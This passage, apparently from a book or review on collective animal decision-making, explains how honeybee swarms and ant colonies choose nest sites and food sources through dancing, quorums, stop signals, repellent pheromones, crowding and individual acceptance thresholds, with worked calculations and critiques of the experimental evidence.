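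Each circuit of the dance contains one waggle run, so counting the runs measures the dance's strength. In the first swarm, the average dance had 37.5 runs for the large box and 14.2 for the small one. In the second, the averages were 34.8 and 13.3. Dances for the large box were stronger because they were longer and had more runs per second. In the first swarm, they lasted 85 seconds against 46 for the small box and contained 0.44 runs per second against 0.31, which together made them about 2.6 times as strong. That swarm also performed 43 dances for the large box and 13 for the small one. In total, the large box received about 1,610 runs and the small one about 185, although part of that gap arose because more scouts were visiting the large box.

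The faster rate explains why Lindauer thought dances for good sites looked livelier. Lively dancers took about 1.2 seconds to circle back between waggle runs, while sluggish ones took more than 2 seconds. The waggle run lasted about 0.6 seconds in both. Since the length of the run indicates distance, bees can vary the return time without making the site seem nearer or farther.

Individual bees varied widely around these averages. Among 78 marked scouts at boxes of the same two sizes, those from the large box averaged 89 dance circuits in total, with a standard deviation of 93. Those from the small box averaged 29, with a standard deviation of 49, and about half never danced. In random pairings of one scout from each box, the scout from the large box danced more in 81% of cases. When groups of six were compared instead, the large box received more circuits in all 40 comparisons. A single dance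 is thus fairly unreliable, and a swarm can rank sites dependably only by adding up several dances.

### How dancing fades

Part of the evidence that scouts shorten their dances with each return comes from Seeley and Buhrman's video study. In the third swarm, 20 bees danced more than five times in one day for a single site. The number of runs per dance fell over time in 17 of them, and the fall was statistically significant in 12, including bees that supported the winning site. In later measurements, dances shortened by an average of 15 to 17 circuits per return. The average decline is nearly linear, though some bees shorten their dances much faster than others. In the study of 78 marked scouts, those that danced for the large box did so for an average of only 28 minutes.

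A scout can usually stop dancing for a site without first learning of a better one. In six swarms, 23 of 27 scouts that first danced for a losing site stopped before following a dance for any other. This suggests an internal cause but doesn't rule out other influences, such as stop signals from rival scouts.

The decline amplifies small differences between sites as well as the threefold one worked through earlier. Suppose scouts for sites A and B begin with dances of 60 and 45 circuits and drop 15 at each return:

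A: 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 150 circuits

B: 45 + 30 + 15 = 90 circuits

A's advantage grows from 33% in the first dance to 67% in the total because its scout makes larger dances and one more of them. This growth depends on each dance being smaller than the last by a fixed number of circuits. If each dance were instead a quarter smaller than the one before, the totals would approach 240 and 180 circuits, and A's advantage would remain 33%.

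Recruitment then widens the gap. Suppose, for illustration, that every 60 circuits bring in one new dancer who behaves like the first, and that uncommitted scouts are plentiful. Each dancer for A is followed by 150/60 = 2.5 new ones, and each dancer for B by 90/60 = 1.5. If each site starts with one dancer, after three rounds A has 2.5³ ≈ 15.6 dancers and B has 1.5³ ≈ 3.4, so A has more than four times as many. A third site with a first dance of 30 circuits would get 45 circuits in total, or 0.75 new dancers for each old one, and its support would die out. Real swarms are less predictable. The supply of uncommitted scouts runs down, and when a site has only one or two dancers, chance can easily end its support early.

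### How often swarms choose the best site

The 2001 study also tested whether this process leads swarms to the best site. Seeley and Buhrman first had to find a box that was acceptable but not ideal. Enlarging the entrance of a 40-litre box from 15 to 60 square centimetres made it unacceptable, and scouts abandoned it. A 15-litre box with a small entrance was suitable. Three swarms preferred the 40-litre box, but accepted the 15-litre box after the researchers spoiled the larger one.

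They then gave each of five swarms four 15-litre boxes and one 40-litre box. The large box stood in a different position each time, and the people counting scouts did not know which it was. Four of the five swarms chose it. If swarms picked boxes at random, the probability of exactly four successes would be

5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but five trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Four successes in five are compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 99%.

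The order of discovery did not determine the outcome. In two of the successful trials, scouts found the large box about four hours after finding one of the others. Scouts recruited slowly to mediocre sites, which gave these swarms time to keep searching while they kept an acceptable fallback. A swarm can combine only the information that its scouts report. In the one failed trial, the two scouts that discovered the large box did not dance for it, so hardly any others visited it, and the swarm chose a 15-litre box.

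Calling the 40-litre box "best" originally meant only that bees preferred it. Seeley and Buhrman acknowledged this and assumed that the preference helps colonies survive. Later figures support this assumption. The probability of surviving the winter was 74% for colonies in 40-litre hives and 28% for those in 15-litre hives.

*Selection of Nest Cavities by Africanized and European Honey Bees* (Schmidt and Hurley, 1995) reports that free-living European swarms also preferred larger cavities. Swarms that could choose between 31-litre and 13.5-litre cavities took the larger one 84% of the time. When each location offered only one size, swarms still occupied 68 large cavities and 22 small ones (76% large). Much of the preference may therefore come from swarms rejecting small cavities rather than comparing the two sizes side by side. Africanized swarms in Costa Rica showed no size preference, so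 the best site also depends on the type of bee.

### Quorum or consensus

Lindauer's two divided swarms were an early sign that a quorum at one site, rather than consensus among the dancers, starts the preparations for flight. Seeley and Visscher tested this on Appledore in 2002 with four swarms and two identical boxes. Each box was attached to a dark hut and had a glass wall, so an observer could count the bees inside and outside. Others filmed the dances and recorded the piping within the swarm.

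| Swarm | Times piping began | Bees at a box when it began | Did the dancers agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10–15 | Yes, temporarily |
| 2 | 1 | 30–40 | Yes, temporarily |
| 3, first day | 3 | 15–20 each time | No, no, yes |
| 3, second day | 2 | At least 10–20 each time | No, yes |
| 4 | 3 | 20 or more each time | Yes, each time |

Piping began ten times, three of them without agreement among the dancers on a site, so agreement was not necessary for piping to start. It was not sufficient either, because in the fourth swarm almost all dances were for one box throughout, but piping started only when about 20 bees had gathered there. It stopped twice when the number fell to about 10, and resumed when the number recovered.

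The measured quorum is therefore 10 to 15 or more bees at the site at the same time, inside and outside combined. It is not the number of dancers or the site's total support, which is larger because scouts spend most of their time back at the swarm. An estimate in American Scientist is that 15 bees visible at a box correspond to about 150 visiting it overall. The higher counts in the table don't necessarily mean that some swarms had a higher threshold, because a scout starts piping only when she next returns to the swarm, as *Moving without a purpose* describes, and numbers at a popular box can keep rising until then.

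A quorum does not guarantee that a swarm will leave. On the third swarm's first day, piping stopped twice as storm clouds gathered, although the box was still full of scouts. On its second day, the swarm took off after 20 minutes in which scouts performed 2,824 waggle runs for one box and 360 for the other. Despite that majority, the cloud of bees split, and the larger part travelled only about 40 metres before the swarm gathered again. An hour later, when the dancing and the scouts were more concentrated on one box, the swarm flew there.

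These counts show only that piping and crowding occur together, but the experiment with five adjacent boxes, mentioned earlier, tested the cause. Spreading the scouts out delayed take-off in all four swarms, which took an average of 442 minutes with five boxes and 196 with one. It is still unclear how scouts sense crowding. They might see one another near the entrance, where there is just enough light, or respond to how often they bump into other scouts.

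### Why support for losing sites collapses

The records are harder to interpret when one site's gain coincides with another's loss. In the Appledore trials, few new scouts appeared at the losing boxes while numbers at the winner were rising fast. When Seeley and Buhrman spoiled the better of two boxes, scouts soon surged to the other. Seeley and Buhrman suggested that the competition for recruits described earlier could be enough to produce this effect. Visscher and Camazine had found evidence that scouts choose at random which dance to follow. If so, recruits should divide in proportion to the waggle runs for each site. With 1,610 runs for one box and 185 for the other, the second would get about 10% of the recruits, then all of them once dancing for the first stopped.

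Scouts from the better box could produce much the same pattern by silencing dancers for the other. Films and counts of an undisturbed swarm show which bees took part, what they did and in what order, but both explanations can fit the same record. To tell them apart, researchers would have to look for a signal passing between rival scouts and then test how it affects the bees that receive it.

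## Experiments on inhibition in bees and ants

Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher, Thomas Schlegel and three colleagues looked for an inhibitory signal in bee swarms and published their results in *Science* in 2012. They already had a candidate, the stop signal, which foraging bees direct at dancers in the hive.

Biologists had heard the stop signal for decades before they understood it. According to *The anti-waggle dance* (2015), a review of the research, early observers thought the signaling bee was begging the dancer for food. In 1993 James Nieh tracked 576 stop signals sent to waggle dancers, and only one led to food for the sender. Most often, the dancer left the dance floor. A bee makes the signal by vibrating her wing muscles, which produces a pulse of about 0.15 seconds at roughly 350 hertz. The piping that prepares a swarm for flight lasts about four times as long and rises in pitch.

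### What the signal does to a dance

The team began with close-up video and sound recordings of 40 dancing scouts, 20 on each of two swarms. Of these, 23 received a total of 109 stop signals from 40 different bees. A signaller typically followed the dancer for about three circuits, then lunged at her and delivered two or three pulses. Of the 109 contacts, 96 came while the dancer was circling back, compared with 73 expected from the length of that phase alone. Dancers stopped an average of 36 seconds after receiving their first signal. Afterwards, 17 of the 23 walked quietly over the cluster, three began piping and three flew off.

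A single signal rarely ends a dance. The 23 dancers received 4.7 signals each on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3. The team thought it likely that inhibition builds up until it crosses a threshold, much as evidence does in a decision variable. The same numbers also fit a simpler explanation, in which nothing builds up. Suppose each signal has the same chance p of ending the dance, regardless of earlier signals. Dancers will then receive 1/p signals on average, with a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p. An average of 4.7 implies that p is about 0.21, so the standard deviation should be

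√0.79 / 0.21 ≈ 4.2,

which is very close to the observed value. A threshold shared by all bees would produce a narrower spread, but thresholds that vary widely between bees could produce this one, so 23 dancers are too few to decide between the explanations.

To test whether the signals caused dances to end, the researchers recorded 109 more dances on three other swarms. They divided each dance into ten equal parts and noted when each of 525 signals arrived. The signals clustered near the end, even in dances of more than 19 circuits. The team reasoned that these long dances would have attracted many signals around the middle if signals and endings both simply became more likely as a dance went on.

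This excludes one alternative but leaves others. For example, scouts gradually lose interest in a site, and followers might be more likely to butt a dancer that is already doing so. Signals also come in bursts, so the 525 signals represent far fewer independent events than the team's chi-squared test assumes. A rough correction is to divide the test statistics, 234 for all dances and 58 for the long ones, by the average burst of 2.4 signals. This gives about 98 and 24, still above the 17 needed for significance at the 5% level. A stricter correction that counted all the signals in a dance as one event would put the result for long dances in doubt.

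### Who signals to whom

The main experiment took place on Appledore, the island where Seeley and Buhrman had tested nest boxes. The University of Bristol's *House-hunting honey bees shed light* describes the design. Scouts could choose between two identical boxes, and the researchers marked each scout with pink or yellow paint to show which box she had visited. At the swarm, an observer held a microphone near one dancer at a time and noted which bee lunged at her whenever a stop signal sounded. The researchers identified the sender of 98% of the signals, and nearly 95% of those came from paint-marked bees, which were scouts that had visited a box.

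The team tested two swarms this way, one after the other. They took the start of piping as the moment a swarm had made its choice. The counts below combine both swarms.

| | Signals from scouts of the other box | Signals from scouts of the same box | Share from the other box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before piping began | 213, from at least 46 bees | 24, from at least 14 bees | 90% |
| After piping began | 185, from at least 70 bees | 210, from at least 79 bees | 47% |

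Before the swarm chose a box, dancers received about nine signals from scouts of the rival box for every one from a scout of their own, far more than the numbers of pink and yellow scouts would explain. The paint showed which box a bee had visited but not which bee she was, so the researchers could work out only a minimum number of signallers. By that count, 46 of 60 signallers (77%) were rivals, a smaller bias than in the signals themselves but still statistically significant.

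Once piping began, the bias disappeared, and dancers received signals from the two groups roughly in proportion to each group's size. The team concluded that the signal produces cross-inhibition before the choice and shuts down dancing in general afterwards, which helps ensure that all the scouts are at the cluster when the swarm leaves and needs guides.

Nobody knows how a scout recognises a dancer for the rival site. She may read the location from the dance, since she usually follows several circuits before she signals, or she may notice an unfamiliar smell. The team thought she probably does not use the paint, because scouts in the first five swarms also signalled to unmarked dancers. However, this does not show that scouts would pick out rivals equally well without paint.

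In a control experiment, two further swarms had only one box available. If stop signals before the choice mainly come from rivals, a swarm with no rival site should produce fewer of them. Before piping began, 26% of 38 dancers in these swarms received at least one signal, compared with 66% of 74 dancers in the two-box trials. After piping began, the figures were 86% of 148 dancers with one box and 77% of 133 with two, so the earlier difference was not due to the one-box swarms signalling less in general. However, about a quarter of the dancers received signals before piping even with no second box, so rivalry cannot be the only reason scouts signal.

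### The strength of the causal evidence

The 2012 experiments show that scouts from rival sites signal to each other's dancers and that the dances end soon afterwards. They do not show how much these signals contribute to the decline of losing sites compared with a shortage of recruits. The team studied nine swarms, but the evidence that scouts target rivals comes from only two of them, and the one-box comparison from two others. Dancers on the same swarm share its weather, history and scouts, so 74 dancers from two swarms provide less information than 74 independent cases would.

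The experiments also measured only part of the causal chain. The stop signal acts on dances at the swarm, whereas a quorum depends on the number of scouts at a site. To connect the two, the team relied on earlier findings that a scout who stops dancing for a site soon stops visiting it. The inference is plausible, but a scout who stops dancing because of a signal might, for example, keep visiting for longer than one who has lost interest, and so continue to count towards the quorum.

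The boxes in the main trials were identical, so they could not show whether the signal helps a swarm find the better site. In a later study, Visscher, Schlegel and Kietzman offered swarms two boxes of different volumes. They have not published the data, but *The anti-waggle dance* reports that many signals came from scouts that had visited the same box as the receiver, and some from bees that had visited neither. The review calls these results puzzling. They suggest that the strong bias towards rivals may depend on the situation, but they do not overturn the 2012 finding.

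No published experiment appears to have removed or added stop signals in a swarm, though removing them would be the most direct test of whether a swarm needs them to reach a decision. *Role of the Vibration Signal during Nest-Site Selection by Honey Bee Swarms* reports a similar experiment on a different signal, which seems to stimulate activity in general. Removing the bees that performed the vibration signal tripled the time swarms needed to take off after choosing a cavity.

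Removing the signallers would be less informative here, because nearly all of them are scouts with a site of their own. Removing a bee that stops dances for box A would also remove a visitor to box B, and perhaps a dancer for it. Signallers are also hard to identify. *Protocol for measuring the effects of an inhibitory signal associated with danger* counts a stop signal only if an observer sees the head push, sees its effect on the receiver and hears the correct sound. It might be better to play artificial signals to the dancers for one of two identical boxes, chosen at random for each swarm. If cross-inhibition matters, swarms should move to the other box more often.

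In *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size*, Bell, Hsiung and colleagues (2021) used a small vibrating probe to deliver artificial stop signals to the comb beside every dancer in six honeybee colonies. They expected weaker effects in small colonies, where bees seem to experience more stop signals and may get used to them. Each trial had a 10-minute baseline followed by 35 minutes with or without the signals. The analysis covered 53 trials and 2,099 dances.

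The artificial signals reliably made bees freeze, but their effect on the length of dances was less clear. Dances shortened more in large colonies than in small ones, as expected, but the average change across all colonies was not statistically significant in the simpler of the two analyses. The difference between large and small colonies appeared when Bell and colleagues set the cutoff at 1,200 visible bees, but not at 1,000 or 1,500. Bees also received signals at a higher rate than is natural, with 0.40 to 0.48 artificial signals per dance circuit compared with about 0.16 natural signals in hives. The 40 dancers in the first swarm recordings received 109 signals over roughly 960 circuits, or 0.11 per circuit. The experiment therefore supports a modest causal effect on dancing that may vary between colonies.

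### Stop signals in foraging

The stop signal is better understood in foraging, where researchers can control what a bee experiences before she returns to the hive. *The anti-waggle dance* describes experiments that Nieh published in 2010. He trained bees to visit a feeder, where some fought with bees from other colonies. He also simulated a predator by pinching visitors on a hind leg with forceps. Bees that had fought or been pinched were more likely to give stop signals when they returned than bees without a bad experience, which rarely signalled. They directed the signals at dancers for the same feeder more often than at dancers for other places.

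Foragers and swarm scouts direct the signal at opposite targets. An attacked forager signals to bees advertising the place she has just left, which reduces recruitment now that it has become dangerous. A scout in an undecided swarm signals mostly to bees advertising a site she has not visited. Her own site has not deteriorated, and she may know nothing about the other one. Foragers therefore use the signal to warn others about a place, while in a swarm it helps groups supporting different sites compete.

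Asian honeybees adjust their stop signals to the danger. Tan, Dong and colleagues (2016), in *Honey Bee Inhibitory Signaling Is Tuned to Threat Severity*, had tethered hornets of two species attack foragers from three colonies at a feeder. Attacks by the larger, more dangerous species led to 2.3 times as many stop signals in the colony as attacks by the smaller one. Signals triggered by the larger species were also about 47 hertz higher in pitch and ended dances more effectively.

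This experiment offers stronger causal evidence than the swarm recordings. Tan and colleagues chose which hornet attacked, and the dancers whose responses they measured had not encountered it. Any difference between these dancers must therefore have come from their nestmates. The nestmates' signals most likely caused it, although an attacked bee might also bring back an alarming smell. When hornets attacked the nest entrance instead, returning foragers and guards signalled to foragers inside. Foragers that received these signals after an attack by the large hornet were 4.8 times as likely as control bees to stay in the nest, so the signal does more than interrupt dances in this species.

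Foragers also produce stop signals even when there has been no attack. When Lau and Nieh crowded a feeder, signalling in the colony increased. The bees that had to wait for food were no more likely to signal, but they received more signals from others. Some bees returning from uncrowded feeders signalled too. A dancer therefore learns little from a single stop signal about whether there is a problem or what it is.

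A colony benefits from responding to many signals together. In *Hive Minded* (2020), Borofsky, Barranca and colleagues combined observations of a hive with a model neuroscientists use for the firing rates of nerve cells. They found that stop signals reduced both dancing and the scent that dancers give off. They also inferred that the signallers probably did not know first-hand that the quality of the food outside had changed.

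In the model, very brief changes in negative feedback made decisions faster and more accurate. The comparison with neurons supports the idea that a colony adds up many weak signals, but it doesn't show that each bee does. The calculation for the swarm dancers illustrates that a colony could respond smoothly to the total number of signals even if every bee treated each signal as a separate chance to stop.

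### A "no entry" signal in ants

An ant's scent trail remains after the ant that laid it has gone, and can keep attracting others after the food has run out. Dancing bees largely avoid this problem because a dance ends when the dancer stops. Theorists had suggested that a repellent mark would help ants. In Science News' *Unway Sign*, Nigel Franks, later one of the stop-signal team, said that adding a hypothetical repellent to a model of ant trails in the 1990s had "vastly increased its efficiency", but that other scientists' reviews of the model were "scathing".

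Robinson, Jackson and colleagues (2005), in *Insect communication*, found such a repellent in Pharaoh's ants, *Monomorium pharaonis*. They let a colony use a forked trail covered with paper, with sugar at the end of only one branch. They then cut out the paper just after the fork on the branch without food. A second colony had a forked trail whose branches had both led to sugar, and they placed the cut paper at the start of one branch and neutral paper on the other.

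Of the 200 ants tested, 137 chose a branch, and 71% of those took the one with neutral paper. Ants that stepped on the paper from the unrewarding branch turned back 55% of the time, compared with 13% on neutral paper. Neither piece came from a trail that led to food, so a difference in attractive scent could not explain the result.

The researchers also located the repellent by placing paper from different parts of the fork on straight trails. On paper from just inside the unrewarding branch, 34% of ants turned back, against 19% on the matching control paper. On paper from the far end of that branch, 27% turned back, the same as on its control. So the mark is strongest at the fork, where an ant has to choose. Ants also began to zigzag before they reached the marked paper, which suggests they could smell it from a short distance.

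When Robinson and colleagues published these results, nobody had identified the substance, and the tests did not show which ants had left it or whether it was meant as a signal. Buckham Bonnett (2013) found that another species, the black garden ant (*Lasius niger*), avoids waxy chemicals that other ants leave behind simply by walking. Such footprints could build up near a fork if many ants entered a branch and soon turned round. The strong response in Pharaoh's ants is consistent with a dedicated signal, but behaviour alone cannot show whether they were responding to a signal or to footprints.

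The repellent also lasts longer than the scent it counteracts. Robinson, Green and Jenner (2008), in *Decay rates of attractive and repellent pheromones*, found that the repellent's effect lasted 78 minutes and that of the ants' short-lived attractive scent lasted 33 minutes. *The Bayesian superorganism* adds that a third, long-lasting scent is thought to mark the whole trail network. Together, the three scents could keep the network in place while ants open and close parts of it. In one simulation, the food moved from one branch to the other after ten minutes. Simulated ants with a repellent found it, while those without one kept returning to the empty branch.

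Like an attacked bee's stop signal, the "no entry" mark discourages others from an option because of what ants found there. Ants can leave the mark without supporting a rival option, so it is not strictly cross-inhibition.

### Crowding at feeders

Crowding can create negative feedback without any signal. If too many ants try to feed in one place, some go hungry and leave. Grüter, Schürch and colleagues (2012), in *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants*, tested how this affects a colony's choices. They gave six colonies of black garden ants access to a T-shaped trail with a sugar feeder at the end of each arm. The ants fed through tiny holes, each with room for up to eight ants, so the researchers could vary crowding by changing the number of holes without changing the food.

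In the first experiment, the two feeders were identical. Each colony had one two-hour trial with each number of holes. The table gives the average share of ants at whichever feeder had more of them after five minutes.

| Holes in each feeder | Maximum number of ants feeding at each | Share at the early leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 51% |
| 3 | 24 | 59% |
| 9 | 72 | 62% |
| 27 | 216 | 63% |

With one hole, the early lead disappeared and the ants divided evenly. In 11 of the 12 trials with 9 or 27 holes, the feeder that was ahead after five minutes also attracted more ants over the whole trial. The identical-options test would therefore give different results for the same colonies depending on the number of holes in the feeders. Ants at the one-hole feeders still laid and followed trails, but crowding cancelled the trails' effect on how the ants divided between the feeders.

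Video showed that this happened because ants that failed to feed were about 3.2 times as likely as full ones to walk towards the other feeder instead of returning to the nest. No ant had to compare the two feeders or know how many others were at each. Crowding may also weaken recruitment, since *Ant Lasius niger joining one-way trails go against the flow* reports that these ants lay less scent after meeting nestmates on the trail or at the food.

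The second experiment tested whether colonies could switch to a better feeder. The ants started with one feeder, and after 15 minutes the researchers added another with three times as many holes. When the first feeder had one hole and the second had three, most foragers had moved to the second within about ten minutes. When the feeders had 9 and 27 holes, most stayed with the first. Results for 3 and 9 holes fell in between.

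The trail to the first feeder could not have faded quickly enough to explain the switch, because this species' scent lasts at least 40 minutes. Grüter and colleagues checked this with a simulation of 500 foragers, in which an ant that found no room to feed wandered at random. The larger feeder had more ants than the first less than four minutes after it appeared, but the trail leading to it became the stronger one only after about eight minutes. The simulated ants switched even when the scent never faded.

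In the simulation, this mechanism failed with fewer than 150 foragers because too few ants were turned away from the smaller feeder to start a switch. It also failed when the feeders were about two metres apart, because the wandering ants no longer found the second one often enough.

Both feeders in these experiments held the same sugar solution, and the second was better only because more ants could feed there. Crowding directly indicates how much room a feeder has, but not how strong its syrup is. In an earlier experiment that Grüter and colleagues cite, colonies of the same species failed to leave a poor feeder for a richer one that appeared later. The colonies that stayed at the nine-hole feeder may have lost little, since it had space for 72 ants at once. In nature, crowding is probably most useful when ants collect honeydew from aphids, because patches of aphids differ mainly in how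 much they produce.

Honeybee foragers can divide between two equal food sources without crowding. Grüter and colleagues attribute this to recruitment rising roughly in proportion to the amount of dancing. Ants, by contrast, respond disproportionately to the stronger of two trails, so they need more negative feedback to remain able to switch to the other.

### Inhibiting rivals or limiting the favourite

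Whether inhibition concentrates a group on one option or spreads it over several depends on who inhibits whom. Suppose 60 members support option A and 40 support option B, and an encounter with an inhibiting member sometimes makes a supporter drop out. If only rivals inhibit each other, each side faces 60 × 40 = 2,400 possible encounters. If only supporters of the same option inhibit each other, as at a crowded feeder, A's supporters face about 60 × 60 = 3,600 and B's about 40 × 40 = 1,600. The table uses an illustrative rate of one dropout per 240 possible encounters.

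| Who inhibits whom | A loses | B loses | Supporters left | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals only | 10 | 10 | 50 and 30 | 1.67 |
| Anyone | 25 | 16.7 | 35 and 23.3 | 1.50 |
| Supporters of the same option only | 15 | 6.7 | 45 and 33.3 | 1.35 |

The ratio of A's supporters to the other side's starts at 1.5. Cross-inhibition removes the same number of supporters from each side, which is a larger share of the smaller side, so the ratio rises. Inhibition aimed at everyone leaves the ratio unchanged. Crowding reduces support for the more popular option by a larger share, so the ratio falls. Recruitment then acts on whatever difference remains. The equations published with the 2012 experiments, which a later section explains, show that cross-inhibition can break a deadlock between equal sites if it is strong enough.

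These effects suit different tasks. A swarm needs one cavity, and a split can leave it unable to fly. A foraging colony can use several food sources at once, and it benefits if it can shift foragers when one source becomes crowded or another appears. *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments* models these forms of inhibition in colonies whose food sources change over time, along with a form in which foragers at the better source convert the others directly. In *Negative feedback may suppress variation to improve collective foraging performance*, Reina and Marshall propose that negative signals may also help by reducing random variation in how a colony distributes its foragers.

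Cross-inhibition, like positive feedback, does not itself favour quality and can strengthen a side that is ahead by luck. It helps the better site only once stronger dancing has brought more scouts there, who can then stop more rivals from dancing. If inhibition started too early, a mediocre site that scouts happened to find first could suppress a better one before it had gathered support. The island trials could not reveal this mistake because neither box was better.

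The unpublished trials with unequal boxes matter for the same reason. Stop signals between scouts from the same site act like crowding and reduce the leading site's advantage. If these signals are as common as the trials suggest, inhibition in a swarm choosing between unequal sites may be closer to the middle row of the table than to the first. Stop signals would then do less to widen the better site's lead, and the swarm would depend more on differences in dancing and on competition for recruits.

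## Experiments on ant colonies choosing between nests

*Temnothorax* colonies respond to how one nest compares with another, even though the ants have no dance to signal a site's quality. Pratt (2005), in *Behavioral mechanisms of collective nest-site choice by the ant Temnothorax curvispinosus*, found that colonies rejected a mediocre nest when the alternative was good but accepted the same design when the alternative was worse. Few ants have the opportunity to compare sites directly, but those few could still be making the comparison for the whole colony.

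### Preventing individual comparisons

Robinson, Feinerman and Franks (2014), in *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, ruled out this possibility with automatic doors. They fitted a radio tag to every worker in six colonies of *Temnothorax albipennis*, each with 70 to 150 workers. They then destroyed each colony's nest and offered it a dark nest, which these ants prefer, and a bright one. A tag reader over each entrance identified arriving ants and opened a small metal door. In the no-comparison treatment, an ant that had entered one nest could not enter the other until the colony reached a quorum and began carrying nestmates. In the control, every ant could enter both nests. Each colony went through both treatments, a week apart.

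| Distance between entrances | Result when no ant could enter both nests | Result in the control | Active ants that entered both nests in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 cm (3 colonies) | 3 chose the good nest | 3 chose the good nest | 5 of 44 |
| 10 cm (3 colonies) | 1 chose the good nest, 2 split | 3 split | 8 of 71 |

Colonies therefore did at least as well when no ant could compare the nests. They were also as fast, since carrying began after a median of 38 minutes in both treatments. The doors probably caused the splits. They let in one ant at a time, so the follower in a tandem run had to wait seven seconds behind her leader. When the nests were far apart, 12 of 14 followers then entered the nest their leader had brought them to. When the nests were close together, only 3 of 10 did, and most of the others entered the wrong nest.

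The doors changed how individual ants searched. Ants that had entered the poor nest and then failed to get into the good one made 4.3 further visits per attempt on average. In the control, ants that moved from the poor nest to the good one made only 2.3 further visits, because they tended to stay there. A similar number of ants visited only the good nest in both treatments, so a quorum could build up there as usual.

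The trial shows that colonies can choose well without individual comparisons, but it is weaker evidence that they never help. Only 13 of 115 active ants entered both nests in the control, so the doors prevented few comparisons, and six colonies are too few to reveal a modest effect. The trial is still more informative than the removal of site-switching bees described earlier, which could not test whether a group chooses the better site because the two boxes were equally good.

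### What rule each ant follows

Researchers have proposed two explanations of how individual ants produce this result. In the older one, scouts that have seen both nests compare them and recruit only to the better one, while scouts that have seen only one nest wait longer before recruiting if it is poor, which gives the good nest a head start.

Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, proposed a simpler rule. Each ant has her own threshold of acceptable quality. She commits to a nest that seems to exceed it and otherwise keeps searching, without remembering the nests she has rejected. In their model, an ant with threshold a accepts a nest of quality b if

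b + ε > a,

where ε is a random error in her assessment. Thresholds vary around an average of 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have an average of 0 and the same standard deviation. The good nest has a quality of 6 and the poor one 4. The margin b + ε − a therefore averages +1 for the good nest and −1 for the poor one, with a standard deviation of √2. It is positive on 76% of visits to the good nest and 24% of visits to the poor one. The chosen values are arbitrary, since nobody has measured the thresholds of real ants.

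A worked example with rounder numbers shows how this rule produces a collective comparison. If a visiting ant accepts the good nest with probability 0.8 and the poor one with probability 0.3, 100 visits to each nest produce 80 and 30 committed scouts. The good nest then has

80 / (80 + 30) ≈ 73%

of the committed scouts, although no ant has compared anything. The share stays at 73% as the remaining ants continue to search, provided that each is equally likely to come across either nest next. If an ant has a 70% chance of returning to the nest she has just left, as Robinson and colleagues estimated from their data, it falls to about 68%.

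Recruitment widens the gap because followers apply the same test as the scouts. If each committed scout leads one new ant to her nest, the good nest gains 64 supporters and the poor one gains 9, which raises the good nest's share from 73% to 79%. A second round raises it to 84%. Bees dance more strongly for better sites, but Robinson and colleagues report that ants do not recruit faster or for longer to a better nest, so quality mainly affects whether they recruit at all.

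The threshold rule can also explain why ants appeared to hesitate. When only the poor nest is available, an ant in the example makes an average of 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 visits before accepting it, compared with 1/0.8 = 1.25 when only the good nest is available, so an observer would see a longer delay at the poor nest. When both nests are available and equally easy to find, each visit has a 0.55 chance of ending the search, so ants make an average of 1.8 visits whichever nest they accept. The difference in delay disappears because most ants that reject the poor nest soon find the good one.

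All the evidence that ants hesitate longer over poor nests came from trials with one new nest, and the difference was absent when ants could choose between nests. Colonies also chose a good nest 120 centimetres away over a poor one 30 centimetres away, although the extra travel time should have cancelled any head start from shorter hesitation.

Ants' apparent comparisons between nests have a similar explanation. In an earlier experiment, 92% of the recruiting ants that had visited both nests recruited to the good one, as if they had compared them. Simulated ants with no memory recruited to the good nest 98% of the time, simply because they tended to reject the poor nest and accept the good one.

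To test more directly whether individual ants compare nests, Robinson and colleagues offered six colonies one good nest and two equally distant poor ones. Among 752 tagged ants, they found 20 that had discovered the good nest and then a poor one before the quorum. If these ants were comparing nests, most should have gone back to the good one, but 11 went back and 9 went on to the other poor one. However, 11 out of 20 is compatible with a true return rate of about 32% to 77%, so the experiment could have missed a fairly strong preference. These 20 ants were also unusual, since most ants that found the good nest stayed with it.

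The data are also consistent with another form of comparison, in which an ant's experience of one nest raises or lowers her threshold for the next. A version of the model with this kind of memory gave almost the same delays. Robinson and colleagues preferred the memoryless rule because it was simpler.

Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, found evidence that ants use memory, at least when alone. They gave single workers and whole colonies of *Temnothorax rugatulus* a good nest, a poor nest or both, and measured how long each took to finish moving the brood. Lone ants took longer with two nests than with one. An ant without memory should on average be faster with two. In the example above, she would make 1.8 visits with both nests available, compared with an average of 2.3 across the two single-nest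 conditions. The extra time suggests that lone ants were comparing the nests.

These findings are compatible if an ant can compare nests but seldom has to in a colony. The experiments also used different species, and a worker would rarely be cut off from her colony in nature. The threshold rule is therefore enough to explain how colonies choose, but it probably doesn't describe everything an individual ant can do.

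Colonies in the 2018 study were faster with two nests than with one. This may be partly because the single-nest trials included many slow moves into the poor nest, whereas colonies with a choice usually picked the good one. It is more telling that colonies that chose the poor nest did so faster when the good nest was also available. A race model predicts this, because the poor nest can win only when support for it happens to build up unusually fast.

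If ants used cross-inhibition, with supporters of rival nests stopping one another from recruiting, a second nest might be expected to slow the colony down. Sasaki and colleagues' result therefore shows no sign of inhibition strong enough to matter, but it does not rule inhibition out. *T. albipennis* scouts sometimes mark a poor nest in a way that makes the colony less likely to choose it later, and ants may use such marks only in some seasons or for worse nests.

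### Why it helps if ants disagree

A single ant with a fixed threshold may reject every nest available if the threshold is too high, or accept the first one she finds if it is too low. A colony whose workers have different thresholds is less likely to make either mistake. When all the nests are poor, the least demanding ants still accept one, and when a better nest is available, more ants accept it than the alternatives.

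The door trial gives some evidence that these differences are stable. Of the 38 ants that could switch between nests in both emigrations, 11 switched or tried to in the first. Six of those 11 did so in the second, compared with 5 of the other 27. General activity did not significantly explain the pattern, and Robinson and colleagues suggest that the persistent switchers had high thresholds. However, the sample is small, and a stable tendency to explore might produce the same pattern.

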